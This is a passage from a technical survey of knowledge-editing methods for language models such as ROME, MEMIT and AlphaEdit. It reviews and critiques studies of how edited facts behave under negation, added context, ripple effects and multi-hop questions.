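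The 2025 paper on bilinear representation links consistent editing to the presence of a bilinear structure in the model. In this structure, a relation such as "capital of" acts as a matrix that connects the vectors for two things, and the same matrix used in the opposite direction gives the reverse relation. If the paper is right, an edit made in one direction could carry over to the reverse in a model with this structure. Better editing tools alone might not be enough in a model without it.

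### Negation

An edit can also take effect where it shouldn't. Suppose someone edits a model to give English as the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. The model should then complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "English", but it should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" the same way.

Liu and colleagues ran this test on two open models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with nine editing methods and four datasets. In each run they made 2,000 edits in batches of 100. They made a second set of edits from negated statements, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not English", which gives four pairings of edit and query. For each pairing, they counted how often the model wrote the edit's exact target, such as "English". The table gives their results for MEMIT on Llama.

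| Dataset | Plain edit, plain query (%) | Plain edit, negated query (%) | Negated edit, negated query (%) | Negated edit, plain query (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2 | 69.4 | 97.8 | 81.5 |
| ZsRE | 95.5 | 87.0 | 94.8 | 83.5 |
| MQuAKE | 96.7 | 60.0 | 95.6 | 79.0 |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5 | 6.2 | 73.7 | 43.6 |

A high number is good in the first and third columns of figures and bad in the second and fourth. On Multi-CounterFact, an extended version of CounterFact, the model gave the edited answer to 98.2% of plain queries and 69.4% of negated ones. The other eight methods did about as badly on negated queries, with rates of 66.9% to 76.7%.

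Negating the sentence doesn't stop the key from matching. The word "not" comes after the subject and can't affect the key at "Darrieux", so the full edit is applied with or without it, and only the later layers can make the answer different. But the editor chose the value by rewarding "English" after "is", without using any sentences in which "English" would be the wrong word.

It is unclear how strongly the 69.4% counts against editing. A negated query has no single right answer, and a language model predicts likely text, which is not always true. People do write sentences like "Her mother tongue is not English", often because a reader might have supposed it was. Unedited models mishandle negation too, and Liu and colleagues don't show how often the same models name the believed answer after "is not" when the fact hasn't been edited.

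The last column avoids some of these difficulties because its query is ordinary. After an edit that says Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English, "English" is plainly a wrong answer when the model is asked for her mother tongue. The model gave the denied answer in 81.5% of such cases on Multi-CounterFact.

That result is strange, but it reflects the editing methods more than the model. The triples they edit have no place for a "not", and the methods search for whatever value makes "English" come next. So unlike a person who is told that someone's mother tongue is not English, the edited model hasn't really been given a denial.

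### The dataset that doesn't fit

Liu and colleagues write that all nine methods collapse entirely on all four datasets when the query contains a negation, but their results on Wiki-CounterFact contradict this. On that dataset, MEMIT gave the edited answer to only 6.2% of negated queries, against 77.5% of plain ones, and the rates for negated queries ranged from 4.2% to 8.2% across the nine methods. By the paper's main measure, these edited models mostly passed. The paper also states that wrong answers are usually more common on Wiki-CounterFact than on the other datasets, but for Llama, the rates in its table are by far the lowest on Wiki-CounterFact.

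The exact-match rule may explain part of the difference. Some answers in Wiki-CounterFact are several tokens long (in one example, the astronomer Carl Sagan's employer is the "British Broadcasting Corporation"), and a single wrong token counts as a miss, so the test could fail to detect a slightly weakened association. But the rule would lower the scores on plain queries too, and those are still at 77.5%, so it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

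An appendix to the paper repeats the test with CounterFact's lenient rule, which only checks whether the new answer is more probable than the old one. Under that rule, MEMIT's figure on negated Wiki-CounterFact queries rises from 6.2% to 80.3%. In roughly three quarters of the cases, the edited model seems to have ranked the new answer above the old one after "is not" but written something else.

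The 6.2% is the better guide to what the model will output, and completing "is not" with some third answer is perfectly acceptable. The 80.3% does show that the edit still shifts probability in the wrong direction. A model that had really exchanged one fact for the other should assign the old answer a higher probability than the new one after "is not", because the old answer is now false. But the relative order of two answers that the model doesn't give is weak evidence about which fact it holds.

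The negation failure is common but not universal. It persists on Wiki-CounterFact, where a negated edit still produced the denied answer to 43.6% of plain queries. The results for Qwen are broadly similar, with MEMIT giving the edited answer to 72.2% of negated queries on Multi-CounterFact and 14.8% on Wiki-CounterFact. Until someone explains why the two datasets differ so much, the evidence doesn't support a general claim that the word "not" has no effect on edited models.

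### Asking whether the new statement is true

Liu and colleagues also gave the edited models the complete new statement and asked them to answer "true" or "false". After MEMIT edited Qwen2.5-7B, the model wrote the new answer in 93.4% of Multi-CounterFact cases but judged the matching statement true in only 37.3% of the scored cases. With the other editing methods, it judged the statement true in 27.0% to 36.3% of cases.

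The score of 37.3% is slightly above the 33% expected from a model that guesses "true" or "false" at random. Chance is 33% rather than 50% because Liu and colleagues excluded every statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it called true before and false after, which count as failures. If a model guesses both times, the four combinations of answers are equally likely. The scoring excludes true-true, and only one of the remaining three (false, then true) counts as a success.

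If the unedited model instead calls every statement false, as a well-informed model should, then answering at random after the edit would score 50%, and an edit that changed no verdicts would score 0%. The 0% baseline seems the most useful comparison, because the edit was meant to change the model's verdict. With MEMIT on Qwen, it did so in somewhat more than a third of the cases included in the score. That is well below 93.4%, but too high for an edit that only attached a word to a name.

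The cases that stayed "false" have two possible explanations. The old fact may still determine the model's answer whenever it judges a statement instead of completing one. Or the model may simply tend to answer "false", a tendency that the prompt's instructions to act as a strict fact-checker and rely only on its own knowledge might well encourage.

Some of the results suggest that a model's general bias towards answering "true" or "false" affects its score. After edits with EMMET, one of the nine methods, Qwen wrote the new answer in only 38.2% of MQuAKE cases but judged the new statement true in 74.1%. With every other method, the true-or-false score on that dataset was below 17%. It would be odd for a model to accept so many facts that it can't produce. More probably, the EMMET edits made Qwen more inclined to say "true" in general. If that bias can raise the score so far, a bias towards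 "false" can presumably lower it.

The results also depend on the model. On Llama, MEMIT scored 64.6% and AlphaEdit 76.5% in the same test on Multi-CounterFact. Liu and colleagues put their Llama results in an appendix and the weaker Qwen results in the main text. Even on Llama, MEMIT scored only 32.8% on MQuAKE.

A simple control would help to separate the two readings: asking the edited model whether it is true that Darrieux's mother tongue is French. If it answers "true", the old fact still determines its judgement. If it calls this statement false too, it either leans towards "false" or has lost the information about her mother tongue. Liu and colleagues report scores only for the new statements, so their results can't settle which reading is right. They do show that an edited model can write an answer without judging it true, and that the edited Qwen does so most of the time.

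Liu and colleagues suspect that edits work like adversarial attacks on image classifiers, in which a little meaningless noise can make a classifier label a picture as a gibbon when it still looks like a panda. If so, an edit finds a hidden shortcut to the output "English" without changing anything that the model represents about Darrieux. The negation results fit this explanation well, but they would also fit if the edit did change what the model represents about her, only crudely, because the editor tuned it on one wording of the question. The verdicts favour the second explanation, at least for Llama, because AlphaEdit's edits made the model answer "true" in about three quarters of the scored cases on Multi-CounterFact. A shortcut that led only to the word "English" would not be expected to have that effect.

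### When added text brings the old answer back

The tests so far change the question, but Xie and colleagues kept it the same and put a short text in front of it. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the question alone but returns to the old answer when the text is added. All three kinds of text they used mention the old answer.

The kind of text that worked best against AlphaEdit made the edited Llama 3 8B return to the old answer in 72.5% of cases. The figure was 70.3% for PMET, a relative of MEMIT, 55.0% for ROME and 52.8% for MEMIT. All four methods had scored between 94.9% and 100% on the plain question. Results were no better on the somewhat larger Qwen2.5-14B, where the same kind of text restored the old answer in 72.6% of cases for AlphaEdit and 74.2% for MEMIT.

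Xie and colleagues built the test set from failed edits, which makes these percentages easy to misread. They took facts that the unedited model answered correctly, edited them with ROME and kept the cases in which the added text brought the old answer back. They did the same with MEMIT and an older method called MEND, and pooled the cases they kept. Every case in the set had therefore already failed with at least one of these three methods. AlphaEdit also failed on 72.5% of these cases, but that doesn't mean 72.5% of all its edits are superficial. Nobody can work out the ordinary rate from these figures without knowing how many cases Xie and colleagues discarded.

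The set still shows that the failure exists and that cases that are hard for one method tend to be hard for others. Some of the added texts may contain real evidence for the old answer, which could justify a person in returning to it too. But one kind of text only repeated the name of the old answer, without making any claim about the subject, and it still brought the old answer back in 68.2% of cases for AlphaEdit. These reversals count against the edit because repeating a name provides no evidence for the old answer.

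Xie and colleagues then looked for where in the network the old answer returns. They ran the edited model on each question with and without the added text, and copied hidden states from the run with the text into the run without it, one layer at a time. At the subject's last token, where ROME writes its edit, copying had an effect in the early layers, where it weakened the new answer but did not strengthen the old one. At the prompt's last token, copying had an effect in the later layers, where the old answer overtook the new one.

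They traced this to attention. Each attention layer has several heads that separately carry information between tokens, and a few heads in the later layers were carrying the old answer to the final position. Switching those heads off in the ROME-edited Llama cut the old answer's probability from 57.2% to 35.6%. But the new answer rose only from 16.5% to 20.7%, so the old one was still more likely, and the heads must be only part of the cause.

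This also fits the fact that ROME and MEMIT leave the attention heads unchanged. An edit can replace what the matrix returns at "Needle", but the heads still work as before, so information that reaches the final token by another route can override the edit.

The source of that information is less clear. Xie and colleagues conclude that the attention heads themselves encode the original fact. But attention heads can copy a word from earlier in the prompt without storing any fact about it, and the added text always mentions the old answer, so copying would produce much the same measurements. To tell the two apart, an experimenter could edit a model to say that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle, then add a text about Portland to the prompt. If the model answered "Portland", the added text would be enough to explain the change, and the heads need not have kept anything about Seattle.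 If it still answered "Paris", and switched to "Seattle" only after a text about Seattle, the old fact would still be somewhere in the model.

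## Do the consequences of an edited fact change with it?

Suppose someone edits a model to state that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son. If the model already identifies Lily-Rose Depp as Johnny Depp's daughter, it should now also identify Jack and Lily-Rose as siblings, even though the edit didn't mention her. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and uses "ripple effect" for everything a model would have to add, change or delete to make its other facts consistent with an edit.

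Some edits have few consequences and others have many. Giving the singer Prince a new sibling affects one family, but moving Rome from Italy to France would change the country of the Colosseum, the language of the city and much else. Nobody can list every consequence, so Cohen and colleagues test only facts within two steps of the edited subject or its new object.

### Six kinds of question

Their benchmark, RippleEdits, draws on Wikidata, a public database of facts in subject-relation-object form. It consists of 2,000 true facts that were new to Wikidata in the months after July 2022, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. Each edit comes with roughly 19 to 27 questions on average. Cohen and colleagues illustrate their six criteria with an edit that gives Prince a new sibling, a stranger called Nicholas Carminowe:

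- Logical generalization: facts that follow from the edit by a rule should change. Nicholas's siblings now include Prince.
- Compositionality I: the model should combine the edit with facts about the new object. The professions of Prince's siblings now include Nicholas's profession.
- Compositionality II: the model should combine the edit with facts that lead to the subject. Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so the founder of that label now has Nicholas as a sibling.
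- Subject aliasing: the edit should hold under the subject's other names. Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling.
- Preservation: other correct answers to the same question should survive. Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sister.
- Relation specificity: facts about the subject that don't depend on the edit should stay as they were. Prince has the same mother as before.

The model writes up to 20 tokens, and the answer counts as correct if it contains the expected name or an alias.

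Cohen and colleagues compared ROME, MEMIT and MEND with a prompting baseline that states the new fact in a sentence beginning "Imagine that". The table gives their results for popular subjects, as percentages.

| Model and method | Logical generalization | Compositionality I | Compositionality II | Subject aliasing | Preservation | Relation specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 5.7 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 100 | 100 | 18.5 |
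| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 6.7 | 45.2 | 21.2 | 100 | 100 | 24.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEND | 25.9 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 100 | 100 | 21.2 |
| LLaMA 7B, ROME | 22.0 | 37.4 | 16.2 | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| LLaMA 7B, prompt | 57.2 | 85.1 | 67.6 | 100 | 100 | 78.0 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, ROME | 36.4 | 29.4 | 41.6 | 100 | 100 | 50.8 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B, prompt | 37.5 | 92.4 | 40.1 | 100 | 100 | 74.4 |
| GPT-3 175B, prompt | 31.0 | 86.1 | 65.6 | 100 | 100 | 83.8 |

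ROME averages 49% on LLaMA across all six criteria, but two perfect scores raise that average. On logical generalization and the two kinds of compositionality, which require the model to draw new conclusions, ROME averages 25% and the prompt 70%. The perfect scores for preservation may also be unreliable. There is only about one preservation question for every two edits, and on the randomly chosen subjects ROME's preservation scores fell to between 10% and 31%, while the prompt still scored 100%.

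The most surprising results are in the relation specificity column. Those questions concern facts that the model had right before the edit and that the edit should not change. After ROME edited LLaMA, the model answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly. ROME's design helps explain this, because the model computes much the same key at "Prince" for all of them.

ROME did no better at logical generalization on the true, recent facts, where it scored 16.7% on LLaMA against 59.6% for the prompt, so its poor results probably aren't due to the edits being false.

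Cohen and colleagues read 200 of ROME's failures on LLaMA and found the old answer in only 20.5% of them. The model abstained in 45%, with words such as "unknown", and gave a wrong answer or unrelated text in the remaining 34.5%. The edit had usually changed the model's answer about the related fact without making it consistent with the edited one.

### Scores for the edits that took hold

These scores exclude many of the edits and questions. Cohen and colleagues first dropped every edit that failed on its own prompt, because if an edit didn't get the model to say that Jack is Johnny Depp's son, it would be unfair to mark the model down for wrong answers about Jack's siblings. They also dropped questions that relied on facts the model didn't have before the edit, which is the control required under the older version of closure.

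The filter makes each score easier to interpret but harder to compare with the others, because each combination of model and method is tested on a different set of questions. For GPT-2 XL, the filter kept an average of 853 of the 2,000 recent edits and 29% of their questions. For LLaMA on popular subjects, it kept 784 of 1,000 edits and 87% of their questions.

The filter also hides how often a method fails to install an edit. If one method installs 90% of its edits and gets 50% of their consequences right, while another installs 50% and gets 70% right, the second has the better ripple score. But across all requested edits, the first gets 45% of the consequences right and the second gets 35%. The prompting baseline also benefits from the filter. Cohen and colleagues left that baseline out for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because at most 20% of the edits were testable on those models.

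Differences of a few points between methods therefore mean little. But the choice of questions can't easily explain a gap of 45 points, like the one between ROME and prompting on LLaMA. That gap suggests that LLaMA had the supporting facts and could often use them when the new fact was in the prompt, but not when ROME had written it into the weights. The evidence from GPT-NeoX is more mixed, because prompting did not improve its scores on logical generalization or Compositionality II.

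### Newer benchmarks

Later editing methods have not solved the problem. In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five methods on GPT-J with questions from RippleEdits. On average, the edited models gave the right new answer for 62.5% of the related facts that should have changed and lost 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same. AlphaEdit, a method designed to protect existing facts, lost the most (71.2%). Its protection presumably can't cover other facts about the edited subject without blocking the edit, because those facts share a key with the edited one.

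The same researchers also tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, this time writing some of the expected consequences into the weights along with each edit. Even with these additions, AlphaEdit scored 60.5% on logical generalization. Their own method, which plans the changes to a group of related facts together, scored 72.1%.

Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to automate the search for consequences. They used a rule-mining program to look for regularities in DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia, and a language model to turn these rules into questions. They then edited three sizes of GPT-2 and scored the answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures word overlap with the expected answer.

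Their main result is a gap of up to 24 points between scores on edited facts and scores on the consequences of those facts. The largest gap comes from fine-tuning GPT-2 Large, which scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the consequences. ROME on GPT-2 Medium scored 16.4 and 8.7 on the same set. But no method scored above 24.6 on the edited facts, so most of these edits probably failed. Without a filter like the one in RippleEdits, a low score on consequences can't show that a successful edit left the consequences unchanged.

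Knowledge Neurons, a method that alters individual neurons associated with a fact, reversed the gap, scoring 1.3 on the edited facts and 14.3 on their supposed consequences. Because the model hardly ever gave the new answer, it can't have been reasoning from it, and it presumably answered the questions about consequences from what it had learned before the edit. The published samples also suggest this. One gives "author" as the expected answer for Carl Sagan's occupation, and another gives Cornell as the college where he studied, although he taught at Cornell and earned his degrees at the University of Chicago.

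The rules also don't always hold. One is that spouses share a nationality, so after an edit that makes the British actress Valerie Hobson Australian, her husband, the British government minister John Profumo, should become Australian too. Someone who learned that Hobson was Australian would have no reason to change their mind about Profumo's nationality, but the benchmark would mark a model wrong for still calling him British.

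Changing a concept's definition should also change what counts as an instance of it. When astronomers redefined "planet" in 2006, Pluto stopped being one, so a model that learned the new definition should list eight planets instead of nine. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (2024) introduced a test set of 452 concepts and 8,767 instances of them. ROME scored between 86% and 99% on the new definitions in three models, but only 14 to 33 on the benchmark's separate score for instances. *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (2024), which also ran ROME on this set, concluded that the method mainly changes the definition and not the relation between a concept and its instances.

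Niu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *RelEdit*, extended the tests to reasoning about related concepts as well as instances, and found that existing editing methods did poorly on it. The best results came from a baseline that stores the edited concepts outside the model and puts them in the prompt. But prompting does not always work better than editing, since in the 2024 benchmark a plain prompt did worse than ROME on the instance score for both GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

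### Where edits do spread

Cohen and colleagues use "ripple effect" for the changes that should follow from an edit. Other researchers use it for the changes an edit actually causes, wanted or not, and try to predict them.

GradSim, an early predictor, uses gradients to compute the direction in which training on each fact would move the model's weights. If the directions for two facts are similar, it predicts that editing one will affect the other.

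Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLARE-ty Amid Chaos*, replaced the gradient with a hidden state. Their method, CLaRE, runs the model on each fact's prompt and records the state h at the subject's last token, in the deepest of the middle layers that earlier work had linked to factual recall. The score for two facts i and j is the cosine of the angle between their states:

CLaRE(i, j) = (hᵢ · hⱼ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖hⱼ‖).

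A score of 1 means the two states point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the keys of the two Seattle towers have a cosine of 0.8, which was also the share of the edit that reached the second tower.

To test the predictor, Baser and colleagues took 1,000 pairs, each with one fact to edit and one control fact, and applied five editing methods to GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. They measured how far each edit moved the model's whole output on the control question, and how much it changed the log-probability of the original answer. They then used rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match in order, to check whether the pairs with the highest scores also showed the largest changes. GradSim's correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 and CLaRE's from 0.70 to 0.92. The relative improvement averaged 62.2%. For MEMIT on GPT-J, the correlation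 rose from 0.582 to 0.838, a 44% improvement.

Those correlations are probably higher than randomly chosen pairs would give, because Baser and colleagues picked the pairs to cover a wide range of effects in a trial run with AlphaEdit. The paper's figures for Llama 3 are also inconsistent. For AlphaEdit, the main comparison gives a correlation of 0.876 with the shift in output, but a later analysis of the same layer and pairs gives 0.652. Both are higher than GradSim's 0.442.

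Baser and colleagues then scored pairs from a collection of 11,427 facts and linked every pair that scored above 0.7. In GPT-J, the fact that Kate Winslet is a British citizen was linked to 1,257 others. One cluster contained 1,149 facts about 397 subjects, and 87.9% of its links joined facts about different subjects. The links are predictions, and not all of them were tested by making the edits, but they suggest that an edit can disturb facts with no logical connection to it.

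When a person learns a new fact, their other beliefs should change according to what it implies. An edit's effect on another fact seems to depend on how similarly the model represents the two facts, as the arithmetic of the editing formula predicts. A model sometimes represents a fact and its consequences similarly, so an edit can get some consequences right without anything resembling inference.

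The CLaRE results support only part of this contrast. They predict how much a fact changes, not whether the change is correct, and Baser and colleagues didn't distinguish control facts that follow from the edit from those that don't. Whether a fact follows from the edit could therefore still affect how much it changes.

Huang and colleagues come closer to testing that, because they counted correct updates and damage separately. The model lost more of the facts that should have stayed the same as their keys became more similar to the edited fact's key. Correct updates were most common at moderate similarity and could become rarer when the keys were very close but the facts needed different answers.

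Huang and colleagues also estimated how strongly pretraining had linked facts, meaning how much they tend to change together when the model's weights change. With most editing methods, stronger links were associated with more correct updates and less strongly associated with damage. Pretraining may therefore create some real connections between related facts that an edit can use. All of these patterns are correlations in one 6-billion-parameter model.

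### When more than one revision is reasonable

All ripple tests need a set of correct answers to score the edited model against. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) argues that often no such set exists. Editing a model is a case of what philosophers call belief revision, and philosophers have no agreed method for deciding which old beliefs to give up when a new one conflicts with them.

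One example is the statement that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. If a model is edited to treat this as true, both men could be American, Canadian, or from another country, so it is unclear what the model should output for Obama's nationality.

How an edit should change related facts depends on how confident the model was in them beforehand. Suppose the model was 99.9% sure that Obama is American and 99.9% sure that Trudeau is Canadian, treated the two questions as independent, and considered no other countries. Before the edit, the probability that both are American was 0.999 × 0.001, and the probability that both are Canadian was 0.001 × 0.999. These are equal, so once the model learns that the two men are compatriots, it should give each possibility 50%.

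Suppose a second model was only 99% sure that Trudeau is Canadian. Before the edit, it assigned a probability of 0.999 × 0.01, or 0.00999, to both men being American and 0.001 × 0.99, or 0.00099, to both being Canadian. After the edit, it should be 91% confident that both are American. A third model with the same doubt about Obama instead should be 91% confident that both are Canadian. All three models would have answered "American" for Obama and "Canadian" for Trudeau before the edit, so an ordinary quiz wouldn't have distinguished them. If we graded them with a single answer key, we would mark at least one wrong even though it had reasoned correctly.

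The problem affects RippleEdits too. Cohen and colleagues say that an edit making Nicholas a sibling of Prince should not change who Prince's mother is. But one of their rules for logical generalization gives a person the mother of any new sibling, which would replace Prince's mother with Nicholas's. It would be reasonable to conclude either that Nicholas is another child of Prince's mother or that Prince is a child of Nicholas's. They could also be half-brothers with the same father, in which case neither one's mother changes.

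RippleEdits counts "I don't know" as a failure, although it can be a good answer in such cases. When LLaMA had the new fact in its prompt, 71% of the failures that Cohen and colleagues read were abstentions, and some of those may have been the most sensible reply available.

### A world with a known right answer

Hase and colleagues built a small artificial world, in which the right revision is known, to address their own objection. They took people, schools, occupations and other items from Wikidata and decided how some properties depend on others. For example, someone who attended a school of architecture is likely but not certain to be an architect. They generated many sentences from this world, with some noise, and trained a language model on them from scratch.

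Hase and colleagues then fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences. An ideal Bayesian reasoner assigns a probability to every statement and updates them all by the rules of probability when it learns something new. If an edit changes where a person studied, the Bayesian model gives an exact probability for that person's occupation. The researchers made the same edit in the language model and compared the two sets of probabilities. They also checked logical coherence, for instance whether the language model's probabilities for a statement, its negation and its combination with another statement were consistent.

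The edited language model's probabilities consistently diverged from the Bayesian ones, and its edits generalized poorly to related facts. Ambiguity about what each edit should change can't explain this result, because the training data determined the answer. But the model learned only ten kinds of relation from simple artificial sentences, so it is uncertain how well the result applies to models trained on ordinary text.

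### Which ripple tests survive

This objection is strongest against tests based on loose regularities, such as the one about Valerie Hobson's husband. Such tests can still be useful if the expected answer is a probability, as in the artificial world, but not if the model has to give both spouses the same nationality.

Consequences that follow from the meaning of the words still follow after an edit. If Nicholas is Prince's sibling, then Prince is Nicholas's sibling, whatever else changes. The expected answers to most two-step questions also still follow, provided that the edit gives no reason to doubt the other step. For example, an edit that makes Nicholas Prince's brother gives no reason to doubt that Prince founded Paisley Park Records, so Nicholas is the brother of the label's founder.

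A test that checks whether other facts stay the same is still valid if the edit has no bearing on those facts. Prince's mother is a poor choice for such a test, but the instruments he played would be a good one.

Researchers can also test consistency without deciding on one correct revision. After the edit about Obama and Trudeau, they could ask for both men's nationalities and accept any matching pair. A model that still answers "American" for Obama and "Canadian" for Trudeau fails under every reasonable revision. RippleEdits doesn't test this way because it scores each question separately.

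The objection therefore applies most to the low scores on logical generalization, because that category includes rules like the one about mothers. ROME's two lowest scores on LLaMA with popular subjects are less affected. They were 16.2% on Compositionality II and 20.6% on relation specificity, and most questions of those two kinds have a clear right answer.

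## Can a model reason with an edited fact over several steps?

Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford, Connecticut. Answering "Which river runs through the capital of Spain?" then takes two steps, or hops. The first uses the edited fact that Spain's capital is Hartford, and the second uses the unedited fact that the Connecticut River runs through Hartford. "What is the capital of the country where Pablo Picasso held citizenship?" also takes two hops, but the edited fact comes second, after the fact that Picasso was a citizen of Spain.

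A person who had accepted the new capital would find both questions about equally easy, but an edited model may not. The river question contains the word "Spain", so an edit like ROME's can take effect and supply "Hartford". The Picasso question doesn't mention Spain, so the model has to work out the country before it can look up the capital, and it may then recall the old one. *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an edited model that names Hartford when asked for Spain's capital but still answers the Picasso question with "Madrid".

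### The first tests

In 2023, *Editing Large Language Models* introduced a score called portability, which covers other names for the subject, reversed questions, and questions one step beyond the edited fact. GPT-J edited with ROME scored 94.9% and 86.6% on rewordings from two datasets, but 50.9% on questions that needed one more step. MEMIT scored 52.7% on those questions.

The edit may not be responsible for most of that drop. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, scored only 55.4% on the same questions, so GPT-J seems to have struggled with the extra step however it received the fact. The editing method still matters, since fine-tuning one layer scored 1.3%.

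*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu et al., 2023) introduced a larger test, built from Wikidata, with chains of two to four facts. It has 9,218 cases with false edits and 1,868 with real changes, such as the British prime minister changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak. After that edit, "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" needs a new answer. Some cases contain several edits. One case makes James Watt the creator of the film character WALL-E and moves the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. The model should then answer that the employer of WALL-E's creator is headquartered in Beijing.

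Zhong, Wu and colleagues kept only chains whose ordinary facts GPT-J could recall one by one. They wrote three versions of each question and counted a case as correct if the model answered any of them correctly. The table shows results on 3,000 of the false-edit cases, each tested with only its own edits in the model. The last column uses chain-of-thought prompting, which encourages the model to write out its reasoning before answering. The unedited models were scored against the old answers.

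| Model and method | Recalls every single fact in the chain (%) | Multi-hop, direct answer (%) | Multi-hop, written reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, unedited | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |
| GPT-J, MEND | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| Vicuna-7B, unedited | 62.4 | 30.2 | 36.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, ROME | 92.1 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Vicuna-7B, MEMIT | 84.4 | 4.9 | 6.7 |

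After MEMIT's edits, GPT-J could state every fact in the chain in 91.3% of cases but answered only 7.0% of the multi-hop questions, so missing facts can't explain these results. The comparison with the unedited model is a little unfair, though. GPT-J's training data may have mentioned the British prime minister's wife many times, which would let the model answer that question without chaining facts, but the data can't have included the answers that follow from invented facts.

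Written reasoning raised ROME's accuracy on GPT-J from 7.4% to 19.9%, while the unedited model didn't improve at all. That is a bigger gain than Zhong, Wu and colleagues suggest when they say that written reasoning helped only slightly. When the edits were real changes in facts, MEND's accuracy rose from 16.0% to 38.2%, not far below the unedited model's 46.8%.

### Errors in the benchmark

Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark in *MQuAKE-Remastered* and reported that up to 33% or 76% of its questions and answers were corrupt, depending on how researchers used it. When researchers put the edits from all 3,000 cases into the model together, 998 cases (33%) are corrupt because an edit from another case changes a fact they rely on. The 76% figure applies when researchers make 100 of the real-world changes and also test the model on the unedited cases, which the original experiments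 didn't do.

Neither problem affects the table above, because the model held only one case's edits at a time. The benchmark's creators also revised the 3,000 cases in September 2024 to remove conflicts, and the table gives their revised figures.

Incomplete questions are a more serious problem for those figures. The audit found that in 672 of the 3,000 cases, all three versions of the question left out part of the chain. One chain runs from Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but the questions only ask for Mohler's own religion. If an edit gives him a new employer, a model shouldn't be expected to change its answer. Even if all 672 cases were impossible to answer correctly after the edits, excluding them would raise ROME's 7.4% only to 9.5%.

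The low scores also appear with a newer model and cleaner data. *Avoiding Knowledge Edit Skipping in Multi-hop Question Answering with Guided Decomposition* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 2,002 cases without conflicts. When the model answered directly, it scored 12.4% after editing with ROME and 13.2% after editing with MEMIT.

Tests that leave many successive edits in a model are harder to interpret. *Knowledge Updating?* (2025) compared ten methods this way, and only WISE, which keeps edits in added weights, showed any portability, with a score of about 10. But ROME and MEMIT had by then lost nearly all of the edited facts, so their failures are not evidence about reasoning.

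### Where the model looks up the second fact

Zhang, Li and colleagues studied how an unedited GPT-J answers two-hop questions. They used the logit lens, which converts a hidden state from any layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. At the question's final token, the linking item (Spain, in the Picasso question) was most prominent in layers 15 to 17, and the final answer peaked in layers 21 to 24. When the question named Spain outright, "Spain" showed no such peak before the answer.

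They then altered the hidden states to suppress the linking item. This lowered the probability of the final answer, most clearly in layers 17 to 19, while suppressing an unrelated word had no noticeable effect. When they repeated the experiment on MLP outputs, the effect was clearest in layers 17 to 21. So GPT-J seems to retrieve the second fact in fairly deep MLPs at the end of the question, whereas when the question states the subject, it retrieves the same fact in earlier layers, at the subject's name.

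*CaKE* (2025) notes that ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all change early layers. By the time the model has identified Spain as Picasso's country, it has already passed the edited layers, and the later layers still return "Madrid". The edited model in effect stores two answers for Spain's capital, and which one it gives depends on how the question is asked.

If this account is right, an edit should work much better in the first hop than in the second. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested PMET, an editing method related to MEMIT, on two-hop questions from MQuAKE. It scored 64.3% when the edited fact came first and 2.9% when it came second. The unedited model scored 50.6% and 41.7% on the same two groups. On a larger set, edits to facts late in the chain had hardly any effect. The model gave the old answer to 44.3% of those questions before the edits and 41.9% afterwards.

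He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, also varied which layer was edited. They edited GPT-J with ROME and tested it on 240 questions where the edited fact was the first hop and 359 where it was the second, using a prompt that encouraged direct answers. The last column gives locality on a separate sample of 100 CounterFact cases.

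| Layers edited | First-hop edit: fact alone, reworded (%) | First-hop edit: two-hop question (%) | Second-hop edit: fact alone, reworded (%) | Second-hop edit: two-hop question (%) | Locality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5 | 28.3 | 79.7 | 3.9 | 76.3 |
| 10 | 89.6 | 22.5 | 72.1 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| 15 | 72.5 | 14.2 | 52.6 | 8.9 | 65.6 |
| 20 | 31.7 | 3.3 | 28.1 | 10.0 | 65.6 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 97.5 | 23.3 | 91.6 | 39.8 | 17.0 |

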